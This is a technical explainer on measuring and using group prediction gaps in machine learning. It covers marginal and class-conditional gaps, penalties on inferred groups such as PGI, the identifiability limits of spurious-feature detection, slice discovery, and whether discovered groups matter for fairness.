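Han and colleagues also prove that $\Delta_p$ never exceeds the average of the yes/no gap over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, which is 0.16 in the example with eleven people. This average equals the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, one of the measures they recommend instead. The area is 0 only if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. It does not depend on a cut-off, but it is still a marginal measure. For the shape model on grass and sand, it is 0.6, the same as before.

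### More than two groups or classes

With several groups, a common choice is the largest rate of positive predictions minus the smallest:

$$\max_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) - \min_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g).$$

Fairlearn illustrates this with 18 cases in three groups, whose rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. The class-conditional gap for the same cases is 1, because the model wrongly predicts yes for both negative cases in one group and correctly predicts no for the only negative case in another. Conditioning on the label leaves fewer cases to count, and here the difference of 1 comes from just three cases.

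The formula also ignores every group between the extremes. Rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a gap of 0.6, and so do rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The variance is 0.09 for the first set and 0.12 for the second. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists the variance with several other summaries, such as the mean deviation from the average, and shows that sampling error tends to inflate such measures.

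With several classes, a single rate of positive predictions no longer describes a group. The *total variation distance* compares the shares of all the predicted classes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|P(\hat{Y}=k \mid G=1) - P(\hat{Y}=k \mid G=2)\big|.$$

Suppose a model predicts "cow", "camel" and "horse" for 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and for 20%, 30% and 50% of the other. The distance is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, which is 0.3. This is the smallest share of one group's predictions that would have to change to match the other group's shares. With two classes, the distance reduces to $\Delta$. If the model outputs probabilities, the average probability of each class replaces its share. With more than two groups, a natural extension is the largest distance between any two.

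*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses this distance to compare the outcomes that a classifier gives to different people. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) notes that demographic parity can take several forms when there are many classes, and instead uses the largest difference between a group and everyone else on any one class. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) squares the difference in average probability for each class, averages the squares and takes the square root.

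These measures can give different values for the same predictions. If the shares of four classes differ by 0.15 each, two upwards and two downwards, the total variation distance is 0.3 but the other two measures give 0.15. The root-mean-square formula also leaves out the last class, so its value can depend on the order of the classes. For the cows, camels and horses, it gives about 0.21 if horses are last and 0.30 if camels are.

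### The same model can have almost any gap

If one group contains all the pictures that a model labels "cow" and the other contains all those it labels "camel", the marginal gap is 1 for every model that makes both predictions, including the shape model. If a coin toss decides each picture's group instead, the gap is close to 0 even for the background model, and with 10,000 pictures it would usually be below 0.02.

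We can also choose groups that give a gap very close to any target $g$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts "cow" for half of the pictures in a large dataset. If we place each picture that the model labels "cow" in group 1 with probability $(1+g)/2$, and each of the others with probability $(1-g)/2$, the gap will be very close to $g$. The gap therefore depends on the model, the partition and the dataset together, and someone who knows only the gap knows almost nothing about the model.

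The gap can also depend on the choice of groups when the groups are recorded rather than inferred. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that gives positive predictions only to Black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race receive a positive prediction, so the gap is 0 for both gender and race. Among the four combinations of race and gender, two have a positive rate of 1 and two have a rate of 0, so the gap is 1.

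The class-conditional gap has its own degenerate partition, which puts a model's mistakes in one group and its correct answers in the other. The gap is then 1 for every label on which the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Kearns and colleagues point out that anyone could similarly accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They regard this as overfitting, and they audit only groups that a restricted class of rules can define from people's protected attributes.

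Algorithms that infer groups often search for a split on which a model does badly, so the gap between the groups depends partly on how flexible the search is. Ahmed and colleagues constrain the network that infers their groups to stop it from memorising the hard examples.

A fixed tolerance is hard to carry over from fairness audits. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives 0.05 as an example, which would allow rates of 60% and 56% but not 60% and 52%. With a recorded attribute, the tolerance applies to groups that stay the same when the model changes. If an algorithm searches for new groups for each model, two models can both have a gap of 0.04 on completely different partitions.

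Errors in the partition also change the gap. Suppose the search is meant to separate matching from mismatched pictures but puts a random fifth of each into the wrong group. Among the cows, the supposedly matching group now has 32 on grass and 2 on sand, and the other group has 8 of each. The background model's class-conditional gap falls from 1 to about 0.44, although the model depends on the background as much as before. This error rate is realistic. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the inferred groups agreed with the true ones for about 97% of coloured digits but only about 80% of objects pasted onto photographs of scenes.

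The marginal gap depends on the dataset, even when the model and the rule for splitting the data stay the same. If the background matched the animal in 90% of the pictures of each animal, the shape model's marginal gap between grass and sand would be 0.8. If it matched in 50%, the marginal gap would be 0. The class-conditional gap would be 0 in both cases.

Parikh and colleagues prove a more general result for a model's internal representation. If the share of positive cases in each group changes, but the cases with a given label in a given group are still of the same kind, class-conditional invariance still holds but marginal invariance may not. These shares can change when new diagnostic criteria fit one group of patients better, or when researchers remove cases to balance a dataset.

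### Predictive group invariance: the gap as a training penalty

Ahmed and colleagues call their training penalty *predictive group invariance* (PGI). Their classifier uses parameters $\theta$ to turn each input $x$ into features, and a final layer with weights $w$ turns those features into a probability $p_w(k \mid x)$ for each class $k$.

An algorithm first splits the training data into a majority group, where the easy but unreliable feature fits the label, and a minority group, where it does not. For each true class $c$, let $P^c$ be the majority cases with that label and $Q^c$ the minority cases with that label. The average predicted probabilities are

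$$\bar{p}^{\,c}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^c}[p_w(k \mid x)], \qquad \bar{q}^{\,c}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q^c}[p_w(k \mid x)],$$

and the classifier learns by minimising

$$\ell(\theta, w) + \lambda \sum_c \sum_k \bar{q}^{\,c}_k \ln\frac{\bar{q}^{\,c}_k}{\bar{p}^{\,c}_k}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is 0 only when the two are identical. The penalty treats $w$ as fixed, so it changes the features but not the final layer, which only the ordinary loss trains.

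The penalty conditions on the true label, not the predicted one, because both averages cover only cases whose label is $c$. With the matching and mismatched pictures as the two groups, the background model gives "cow" an average probability of 0.8 for cows in the majority and 0.2 for cows in the minority. The divergence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.83.$$

The camels contribute the same amount, for a total of about 1.66. Without the conditioning, a model that uses only the background would give "cow" an average probability of 0.5 in both groups, and its penalty would be 0.

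PGI's penalty is related to the class-conditional gap but is on a different scale, because the gap cannot exceed 1 and the penalty is a divergence with no upper limit. If the background model used probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence for each class would rise to about 4.5. A small penalty still guarantees a small gap in average probabilities, since the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. For the background model at 0.8 and 0.2, this limit is about 0.64 for each class, and the actual distance is 0.6.

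Unlike the gap, the divergence also depends on the order of the two groups. Suppose the majority's average probabilities for a class are 0.99 and 0.01, and the minority's are 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 1.61 in the order Ahmed and colleagues use, and 0.64 with the groups reversed. They chose this order because predictions for the majority tend to be confident and correct, so the penalty should pull the minority's predictions towards the majority's.

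That reasoning applies only when one group is easy and the other is hard. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) applied PGI to recorded domains that all contained a bias, where the right direction was unclear. It chose the direction by domain size, taking $P^c$ from the majority domain and $Q^c$ from the minority.

Like $\Delta_p$, the penalty compares only averages. If every cow in the majority gets a probability of 0.7, while half the cows in the minority get 0.9 and half get 0.5, the penalty for cows is 0. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a stricter alternative that compares the whole distribution of features within each class.

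The constant model, which always gives "cow" a probability of 0.5, is again a problem. Its predictions are the same everywhere, so its penalty is 0 and its total loss is just the ordinary loss. On the 100 pictures, that loss averages 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the background model. With the penalty included, the constant model has a lower total loss than the background model once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12. The shape model has a loss of 0 and a penalty of 0, so it beats both at any $\lambda$, but this helps only if training can find it.

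## When is a small gap evidence that a model ignores a spurious feature?

A small gap suggests that a model ignores a spurious feature only if a model that used the feature would have a larger gap. Whether it would depends mostly on the groups. The spurious feature must relate to the label differently in each group, and the features that ought to decide the answer must predict the label equally well in both. The gap must also compare only cases that ought to get the same prediction, which usually means cases with the same true label. The model must also be accurate, because a model that always makes the same prediction has no gap between any groups.

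### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose two photographers each took 50 of the 100 pictures of cows and camels: 20 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 20 camels on sand and 5 camels on grass. The background model predicts "cow" for 20 of the 25 cows in each group, so its class-conditional gap is 0 even though it uses only the background.

Something similar can happen with real data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained a classifier of toxic comments on data in which mentions of gender were a shortcut to the label. They formed two groups by whether a comment mentioned religion. The shortcut worked for 95% of the comments in one group and 80% in the other. On held-out data with the same pattern, the classifier's accuracy differed by 0.095 between the groups. On a test set where mentions of gender had no link to toxicity in either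 group, the difference was only 0.006, although overall accuracy had dropped from 0.89 to 0.73. It was the same classifier, with the same shortcut. (The difference also shrank on two of their three other datasets, but it grew on coloured digits.)

The groups can also differ in how clearly the animals are visible. Suppose many pictures with matching backgrounds are blurred, while all those with mismatched backgrounds are sharp. A model that uses shape for sharp pictures and the background for blurred ones gets every picture right. Its gap is 0 for both cows and camels, but it will fail on blurred cows on sand. If half of the matching pictures are blurred, a model that uses only shape and guesses on the blurred ones would have a gap of 0.25, even though it ignores the background.

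The shape model's marginal gap of 0.6 between grass and sand showed why groups should be compared on examples with the same label, but sometimes matching on the label is not enough. If one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than another's, a good model may well detect a larger share of them, and the scanner has nothing to do with the resulting gap.

### One dataset, two explanations

All of this assumes that someone knows which feature is spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify it, even when the data come from several environments, if nobody recorded which environment each case came from.

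The example has a yes/no label and two yes/no features, say the shape and colour of a digit. The data combine two environments of equal size and could have arisen in two ways. In one, shape determines the label, apart from some noise, and colour is only correlated with the label. In the other, the roles of shape and colour are reversed.

| | If shape is the stable feature | If colour is the stable feature |
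|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Agreement after pooling | shape 75%, colour 85% | shape 75%, colour 85% |

The match extends beyond these averages. In both histories, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled cases therefore can do no better than guess which history produced them. If the environments are marked, it is easy to tell the histories apart, because only one feature has the same relationship to the label in both environments.

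The inferred-group gap has the same problem. If we split the cases by whether colour agrees with the label, a model that uses only colour has a class-conditional gap of 1 and a model that uses only shape has a gap of 0. If we split them by whether shape agrees with the label, the gaps swap. We can therefore make either model look invariant by choosing the split, and nothing in the pooled data favours one split over the other.

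Lin and colleagues' theorem generalizes the example. For essentially any pooled distribution that contains a spurious feature, a different process, in which some of the spurious features are stable, could generate the same distribution.

Lin and colleagues also tested this on images. In the usual coloured digits, shape is the stable feature, and they built a second version in which colour is. In both test sets, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL reached an accuracy of 67.2% on the usual version and 17.8% on the new one. It learned shape both times, as expected, since the two versions' training data had the same statistics. Ordinary training failed on the usual version, with 14.5%, but reached 80.1% on the new one. Invariant risk minimisation with the true environments worked on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%.

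A method that succeeds without environment labels does so because its built-in assumption happens to fit the data. A small gap between EIIL's groups cannot confirm that its reference model relied on the spurious feature.

### What extra information restores

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to use some additional information $Z$ about each case, such as the time or place of a photograph, and to form groups from $Z$ alone. Write $X_v$ for the stable features, $X_s$ for any one spurious feature and $\rho(Z)$ for a grouping based on $Z$. The entropy $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ measures how much uncertainty about the label remains. The stable features must leave nothing for the grouping to add, whichever grouping we choose:

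$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

And for each spurious feature, at least one grouping must change its link to the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that their method selects exactly the stable features if and only if these requirements hold. The proof covers choosing from a list of separate features and some linear versions of the problem. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, which build their own features from pixels, and they point out that none exists for invariant risk minimisation either.

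A grouping that can depend freely on the label breaks the requirement on the stable features. For example, it can put mislabelled digits in their own group, which makes shape look like an unstable feature. Lin and colleagues count EIIL among the methods vulnerable to this problem.

The extra information can help even if it doesn't include the spurious feature. In one experiment, the task was to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature was gender. The method used other annotations, such as youth, eyeglasses and blond hair, but not gender. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. EIIL reached 50.5%, and invariant risk minimisation with groups based on gender reached 75.0%.

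But more information does not always help. In classifying land cover from satellite data, groups based on location gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent, while groups based on climate gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the fact that climate itself helps predict what grows in a place, which violates the requirement on the stable features. EIIL reached 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training, and Lin and colleagues suspect that its reference model had learned the spurious features this time.

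### Several shortcuts, and groups with different labels

Chen and colleagues showed that the groups can be inadequate even when the reference model relies only on spurious features, and they proposed two criteria for the groups.

Their *falsity exposure* criterion requires that if a spurious feature, or a combination of them, has the same link to the label in every group, it has no link to the label at all. Otherwise a model can use it and still count as invariant.

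Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of the pictures and the time of day matches it in 70%, because most cows were photographed by day and most camels by night. For each animal, background and time of day are independent. A reference model that uses both cues will follow the background when they conflict, because the background is more reliable. Environment inference then separates pictures with matching backgrounds from those with mismatched ones. The time of day matches the animal in 70% of the pictures in each group, so a model that uses only the time of day has a class-conditional gap of 0.

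Chen and colleagues reproduced this with digits that carried both a colour and a small patch as shortcuts. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. They applied invariant risk minimisation to several sets of groups, choosing the settings on data like the test data. EIIL's groups gave 63.6% accuracy, and a perfect split into majority and minority cases gave 63.9%. Inferring that split more accurately would therefore hardly have helped, because it was the wrong split to use.

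Their own method, SCILL, sorts cases by the reference model's score and keeps dividing them until the score no longer helps predict the label within a group. In the animal example, the four combinations of background and time of day have different scores and end up in different groups, so the model that uses only the time of day now has a gap of 1 between day and night. On the digits, SCILL reached 67.5%.

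*Label balance* requires each group to have the same proportions of the labels. This matters because invariant risk minimisation compares labels given the model's output. Suppose a model recognises 90% of cows and 90% of camels by shape in every group. If half of one group are cows, then 90% of the pictures it calls "cow" are cows. If nine tenths of another group are cows, the figure is almost 99%. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore penalise a model that never used the background. The class-conditional gap, which compares cows with cows, avoids this problem, but the marginal gap does not.

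Real inferred groups can be very unbalanced. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the second. Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on HANS, a dataset where sharing many words is no longer a clue that one sentence follows from the other. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, accuracy was 64.9% for ordinary training, 65.4% with EIIL's groups and 69.1% with SCILL. Neither balancing the labels in EIIL's groups (63.9%) nor using SCILL's groups without balancing (64.3%) was enough by itself. SCILL's gain is modest, given that repeated runs of ordinary training varied by about three points. The reference model also used syntactic features that researchers had designed by hand, so people supplied the knowledge of the shortcut.

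### How different are the inferred groups in practice?

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, measured how well EIIL separates minority cases on standard benchmarks. For each class, they subtracted the share of minority cases (such as waterbirds on land) in one environment from the share in the other. On datasets with spurious correlations, the difference averaged 28.7 percentage points. It was 16.6 and 50.5 points for the two classes of birds, and 14.1 for celebrities with blond hair. For toxic comments, it was only 0.8 points in the class with few cases, and for two classes of MNLI it was 1.1 and 1.9.

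If a model relies completely on a yes/no attribute, its class-conditional gap equals the difference in minority shares. Such a model would have gaps of about 0.17 and 0.51 on the birds and 0.14 on the blond celebrities. On the toxic comments its gap would be only 0.008, well within any tolerance an auditor is likely to set. A gap of 0.01 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model ignores the attribute on one dataset and worthless as evidence on another, and nobody can check which case applies without attribute labels.

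Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute the small differences to the kind of imbalance. In the comments and MNLI, some attributes are rare but only weakly predict the label, so the model's final outputs, which EIIL uses, contain little information about them.

### Training on inferred groups

Training experiments provide a more direct test. If making predictions similar across inferred groups reduces a model's reliance on a spurious feature, its accuracy should rise on cases where that feature points to the wrong answer.

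Ahmed and colleagues tested their penalty, predictive group invariance, on three artificial datasets. In the first, each digit had its own colour 80% of the time. For the other two, they pasted objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, onto plain colours or onto scenes, with nine kinds of object and 800 training images of each. They used EIIL to infer the groups after one pass through the data. The tests included a "systematic shift", in which each object appeared with a colour or scene that usually belonged to another.

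| Dataset | Ordinary training, usual pairings | With penalty, usual pairings | Ordinary training, swapped pairings | With penalty, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.6% | 99.1% | 38.7% | 98.5% |
| Objects on colours | 90.6% | 78.2% | 1.1% | 51.6% |
| Objects on scenes | 81.1% | 75.0% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The results on the digits were close to a complete success. For objects on colours, accuracy improved greatly but fell by 12 points on ordinary images. For objects on scenes, it improved by only 7 points, partly because the inferred groups were less accurate. With the true groups, accuracy on swapped scenes rose to 42.7%, still far below the 70.6% for the usual pairings.

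Achieving these scores also required some knowledge of the shift. Ahmed and colleagues chose the penalty's weight and other settings using validation images that included swapped pairings. When they validated only on images like the training data, the penalty's accuracy on swapped digits dropped from 98.5% to 58.2%. For objects on colours, the best method selected this way reached 10.5%. Both figures still beat ordinary training, but someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is should expect results closer to these.

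The data matter at least as much as the penalty. In the digits above, the exceptions had colours that no digit usually had. When Ahmed and colleagues instead gave the exceptions the usual colours of other digits, ordinary training reached 97.6% on the swapped test without using any groups.

Han and Zou (2024) later improved on these methods in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*. To infer groups, they train a classifier whose output is closely linked to the label in the training data but linked differently in a second dataset, where the groups occur in different proportions. A stable feature would have the same link to the label in both datasets. They then train the final model on mixtures of images or texts from different inferred groups. The table compares this model's worst-group accuracy with that of a similar method that uses the true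 groups.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 3.4% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Birds | 62.6% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 47.7% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Toxic comments | 58.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

This is strong evidence that inferred groups can be nearly as useful as true ones. It is also consistent with the impossibility result, because knowing which dataset a case came from is the kind of extra information Lin and colleagues ask for. Han and Zou say the second dataset can also be made by resampling the training data according to a model's mistakes, but that again requires assuming that mistakes mark the spurious feature. They also used worst-group accuracy on validation data with the true groups marked to decide when to stop training.

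Ghaznavi and colleagues used no group labels. They retrained only the last layer of an ordinary model, on equal numbers of cases with high and low losses, and chose the settings by accuracy in the worst environment that EIIL had inferred. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 88.4% on the bird dataset and from 47.4% to 85.3% on the celebrity dataset. On pictures of cars with two shortcuts, it rose from 18.7% to 82.1%, better than two methods that used group labels. Those labels covered only one of the shortcuts, and the methods that relied on them were less effective against the other. Ghaznavi and colleagues try to make a model depend less on whatever feature it has learned to use as a shortcut. They do not try to prove that the feature is a shortcut, and they do not regard their method as a way around the impossibility result.

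Researchers can compute worst-group accuracy on all of these benchmarks because they already know the spurious feature in each one. The gains on these benchmarks are real. On a dataset where nobody knows the shortcut, the same procedure would produce groups and a gap, but there would be no worst-group accuracy to check them against.

### Mislabelled cases and outliers

XRM and other methods that treat a model's mistakes as a minority group can also pick up mislabeled examples and corrupted images. Training should give these less weight, even though it should give more weight to a neglected minority.

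A few wrong labels can produce a large gap even when a model ignores the background. Suppose that in 1,000 pictures the background matches the animal 95% of the time, and 2% of the labels are wrong regardless of background. The background model's mistakes, which form the inferred minority group, are 49 correctly labelled animals on the wrong background and 19 mislabelled animals on the usual one, so more than a quarter of the group is label noise. A model that recognises every animal by shape agrees with the recorded label for 72% of this group and nearly all of the rest, which gives it a class-conditional gap of about 0.28. Training could close that gap only by teaching the model to reproduce wrong labels or by making it worse on the other pictures.

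Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, try to separate the two kinds of mistake. For each case, they compute how the parameters of a trained model would have to change to reduce the loss on that case. For logistic regression, this is the input multiplied by the size and direction of the error:

$$(p_i - y_i)\,(x_i, 1).$$

Cases the model classifies correctly end up near zero. Misclassified members of a minority should form a cluster, because similar changes would help all of them, while outliers should be isolated. A standard clustering algorithm then finds the groups and discards the isolated points.

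A score of 1 means that the inferred groups match the true ones perfectly, and a score near 0 means that they match no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues' method scored 0.69 on artificial data, with or without 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped labels lowered the score of a rival method, which clusters the model's features, from 0.60 to 0.46. On the bird images, Zeng and colleagues' method scored 0.75 before and after they flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. These errors were random, but if annotators often mislabelled the same kind of bird, the mistakes could also form a cluster, which the method would treat as a minority.

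EIIL's groups scored 0.01 on the clean birds, yet training on them raised worst-group accuracy from 60.8% to 69.2%. On the COMPAS records, its groups scored about 0, and worst-group accuracy fell from 47.1% to 5.9%. So an improvement after training is weak evidence that the groups are the intended ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that EIIL's criterion suits environments better than groups like the intended ones, which on COMPAS were combinations of race, sex and outcome.

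### The wrong groups can do harm

Alloula and colleagues examined the choice of groups on its own by building the groups from recorded attributes instead of inferring them. They applied four established mitigation methods to digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. The design copies a real problem with X-rays, in which a model diagnosed one sex better than the other and balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were distributed differently between men and women.

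In one set of experiments, a shortcut attribute agreed with the label in 95% of one group and 80% of the other. Dividing the data by both the shortcut and the label raised the area under the ROC curve by more than 0.07 in some experiments. This area measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Dividing the data by the two groups whose performance visibly differed made results worse than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments. Dividing it into random groups usually made results worse too.

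The groups that did harm can still reveal the shortcut, even though reweighting them does not fix it. A model that relied on the shortcut completely would have a class-conditional gap of 0.15 between the groups. But when both groups get equal weight, the shortcut still agrees with the label 87.5% of the time, so training still favors using it.

This was true even of the difference in accuracy between those two groups. For the two methods that reweight data, the difference averaged 0.064 without mitigation, 0.072 when Alloula and colleagues used the groups themselves for mitigation, and 0.032 when they used the shortcut and the label instead. Moderate errors in assigning cases to groups did much less damage than choosing the wrong attribute. The reweighting methods did worse once more than 10% of the assignments were wrong, but they still did better than ordinary training.

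## Do the groups correspond to people who could be treated unfairly?

An algorithm returns an inferred group as a list of cases, and someone then has to work out what the cases have in common, if anything. A researcher who only wants a more reliable model can skip this step, because the training methods need only the split, but anyone making a claim about fairness has to do it. A rejected loan applicant may have been treated unfairly, but a waterbird is not wronged when its photograph is misclassified.

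### Can people say what a discovered group is?

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, put this question to ten people. Their method uses a generative model, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic artificial image. Moving the numbers steadily in one direction gradually changes the image, for example from a young face to an old one. Li and Xu searched for the direction along which a classifier's predictions changed most, and penalised directions that altered what the classifier was meant to detect. They could also steer the search away from known attributes. Each direction splits the images into two groups, one on either side of a dividing plane.

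The ten people looked at series of images that moved along a discovered direction, and named what was changing or said they could not tell. They did not know whether Li and Xu's method or a rival one had found the direction. For classifiers that predict gender from faces, Li and Xu had steered the search away from age, eyeglasses, pose and smile. In one of four set-ups, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length. In another, the most common answer was age, which the search was supposed to avoid, and skin tone came second with 36%. Li and Xu suspect that the direction mixed the two. For images other than faces, the most common answers included the number of beds, for a classifier of bedrooms, and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower.

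The 68% figure has some problems. The same direction made men balder and changed the length of women's hair, and Li and Xu merged the two answers into one. In other images, lighting changed together with beards. The study also measured whether people agreed on a name, which is easier than choosing the right one. In a separate experiment on faces, Li and Xu compared the discovered direction with the direction of whichever known attribute affected the classifier most. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.06 for one classifier and 0.17 for the other. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space would average about 0.035. Li and Xu could still recognise the expected attribute, pose, in the images they show, so people can give a sensible name to a direction that mostly consists of something else.

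*LOGAN* (Zhao and Chang, 2020) sorts online comments into clusters of similar comments, favouring clusters within which a toxicity classifier is much more accurate for one demographic group than for another. A second algorithm names the clusters. The method infers the clusters but needs demographic labels, because it compares the classifier's accuracy on comments that mention White people with its accuracy on comments that mention Black people in the same cluster.

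Over the whole test set, accuracy was 80.8% for the first kind of comment and 76.0% for the second. In the worst cluster, the figures were 76.7% and 55.2%, a gap of 21.5 points. Zhao and Chang ran a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, and printed each cluster's top 20 words. The worst cluster's list included "supremacist", "kkk", "president" and "voters". The list for a cluster with a gap of only 0.6 points included "people", "like", "get" and "think".

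Zhao and Chang conclude from this that the most biased cluster includes a topic on supremacy. They may be right, but the words would fit a cluster about American elections just as well, and nobody checked which description matches the comments the classifier gets wrong. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because it was the largest among several clusters, and a cluster could qualify with as few as 20 comments about each race. With groups that small, a classifier that is right 80% of the time for everyone would show a gap of ten points or more about half the time.

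### Testing a description on new cases

The best evidence on whether such descriptions are correct comes from slice discovery, the search for subsets of the data ("slices") where a model makes many mistakes. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs. They ran two leading slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made slices by picking misclassified photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, with 20 photographs from each. For every slice, the students described where they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description.

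Johnson and colleagues then checked the 180 descriptions by gathering up to 40 photographs that matched each one. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the descriptions, and 51% of those were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
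|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. People found the slices from both algorithms about equally coherent, but their descriptions of Domino's slices were correct far more often, as the last column shows. Descriptions of the algorithms' slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of those slices overall (60% compared with 61%).

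People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the two algorithms' slices, including one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of slices, they gave three different descriptions.

A description can fit a slice and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs in any weather, and 100 of 1,000 photographs show snow. It misses 30 of the snowy signs and 270 of the others. An algorithm that looks for similar photographs with many mistakes could return 20 of the missed signs in snow. Everyone who sees them will say "snow", but the detector does as well on the full set of snowy photographs as on the rest. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms are built to return mistakes, so they can pick an unrepresentative sample from a group that the model handles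 well. *What Is Wrong with My Model? (2024)* concludes that slice discovery is good for generating hypotheses, and that testing one requires all the examples that meet the description, including those the algorithm left out.

The inferred groups in earlier sections carry the same risk, because the algorithms that form them also choose cases by how the model behaves on those cases. A name given to such a group afterwards is a hypothesis about cases outside the group.

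Searching through many possible patterns makes the problem worse, because the largest difference found is often partly due to chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose splitting the data in two. The auditor lists candidate properties in advance, such as whether a question is long, and uses one half of the data to select those with unusually large differences in error rate. A property is confirmed only if the other half shows a difference of at least ten points in the same direction. In a test with a deliberately built-in difficulty, the largest difference was 67 points in the first half and 48 in the second.

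Repantis and colleagues also audited a language model's answers on two public benchmarks. SliceLine, an existing search tool, found groups with high error rates on both, but none of the 48 properties they tested passed even the first stage. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the errors at random so that no real pattern remained. With the settings for one benchmark, at least one property still passed the first stage in 23% of runs, and at least one was confirmed on new data in 8.5%, so the second check reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

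Failing the test is weak evidence against a difference when there are few cases. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. If an auditor's description fails on 60 new cases, the auditor can conclude only that any difference is probably not very large.

Later tools address different parts of the problem. *HiBug2 (2025)* warns that automatic descriptions can be irrelevant or contradictory, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". *GH-ESD (2025)* starts from a stated hypothesis, scores how strongly each case fits it, and checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. *ProbeAgent (2026)* groups the failures of AI agents and writes a description of each group. Two annotators accepted 28 and 26 of 30 descriptions as fitting the failure they were shown, and each correctly rejected 25 of 30 similar descriptions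 from other groups. This is good evidence that the descriptions are clear, but the study could not show that agents fail more often where a description applies, because every case was a failure.

The search can still be useful. In a study of the exploration tool *Divisi (2025)*, many of the patterns that participants found in airline data went against their intuitions, so they might not have thought to look for them. The safe procedure is to write the description down, have someone who cannot see the model's predictions apply it to new cases, and recompute the class-conditional gap between the cases that fit it and those that do not.

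### Must the group matter in social life?

Suppose a description passes this test, so that a lender's model really does reject more of the applicants who use a certain web browser, even among those who would have repaid. The model has a flaw, but does it treat those applicants unfairly? The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats this as a matter of finding reasons to be concerned about differences between groups and reasons for choosing which groups to look at.

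One answer is that a group must be *socially salient*. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people deal with one another in many settings. Sex and race clearly qualify. The legal scholar Wachter reviews this view and its rivals in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*. She describes Lippert-Rasmussen's version as strict because it also requires that it be evident who belongs to the group. Moreau, another theorist in the review, gives people with bushy eyebrows as an example of a group without protection.

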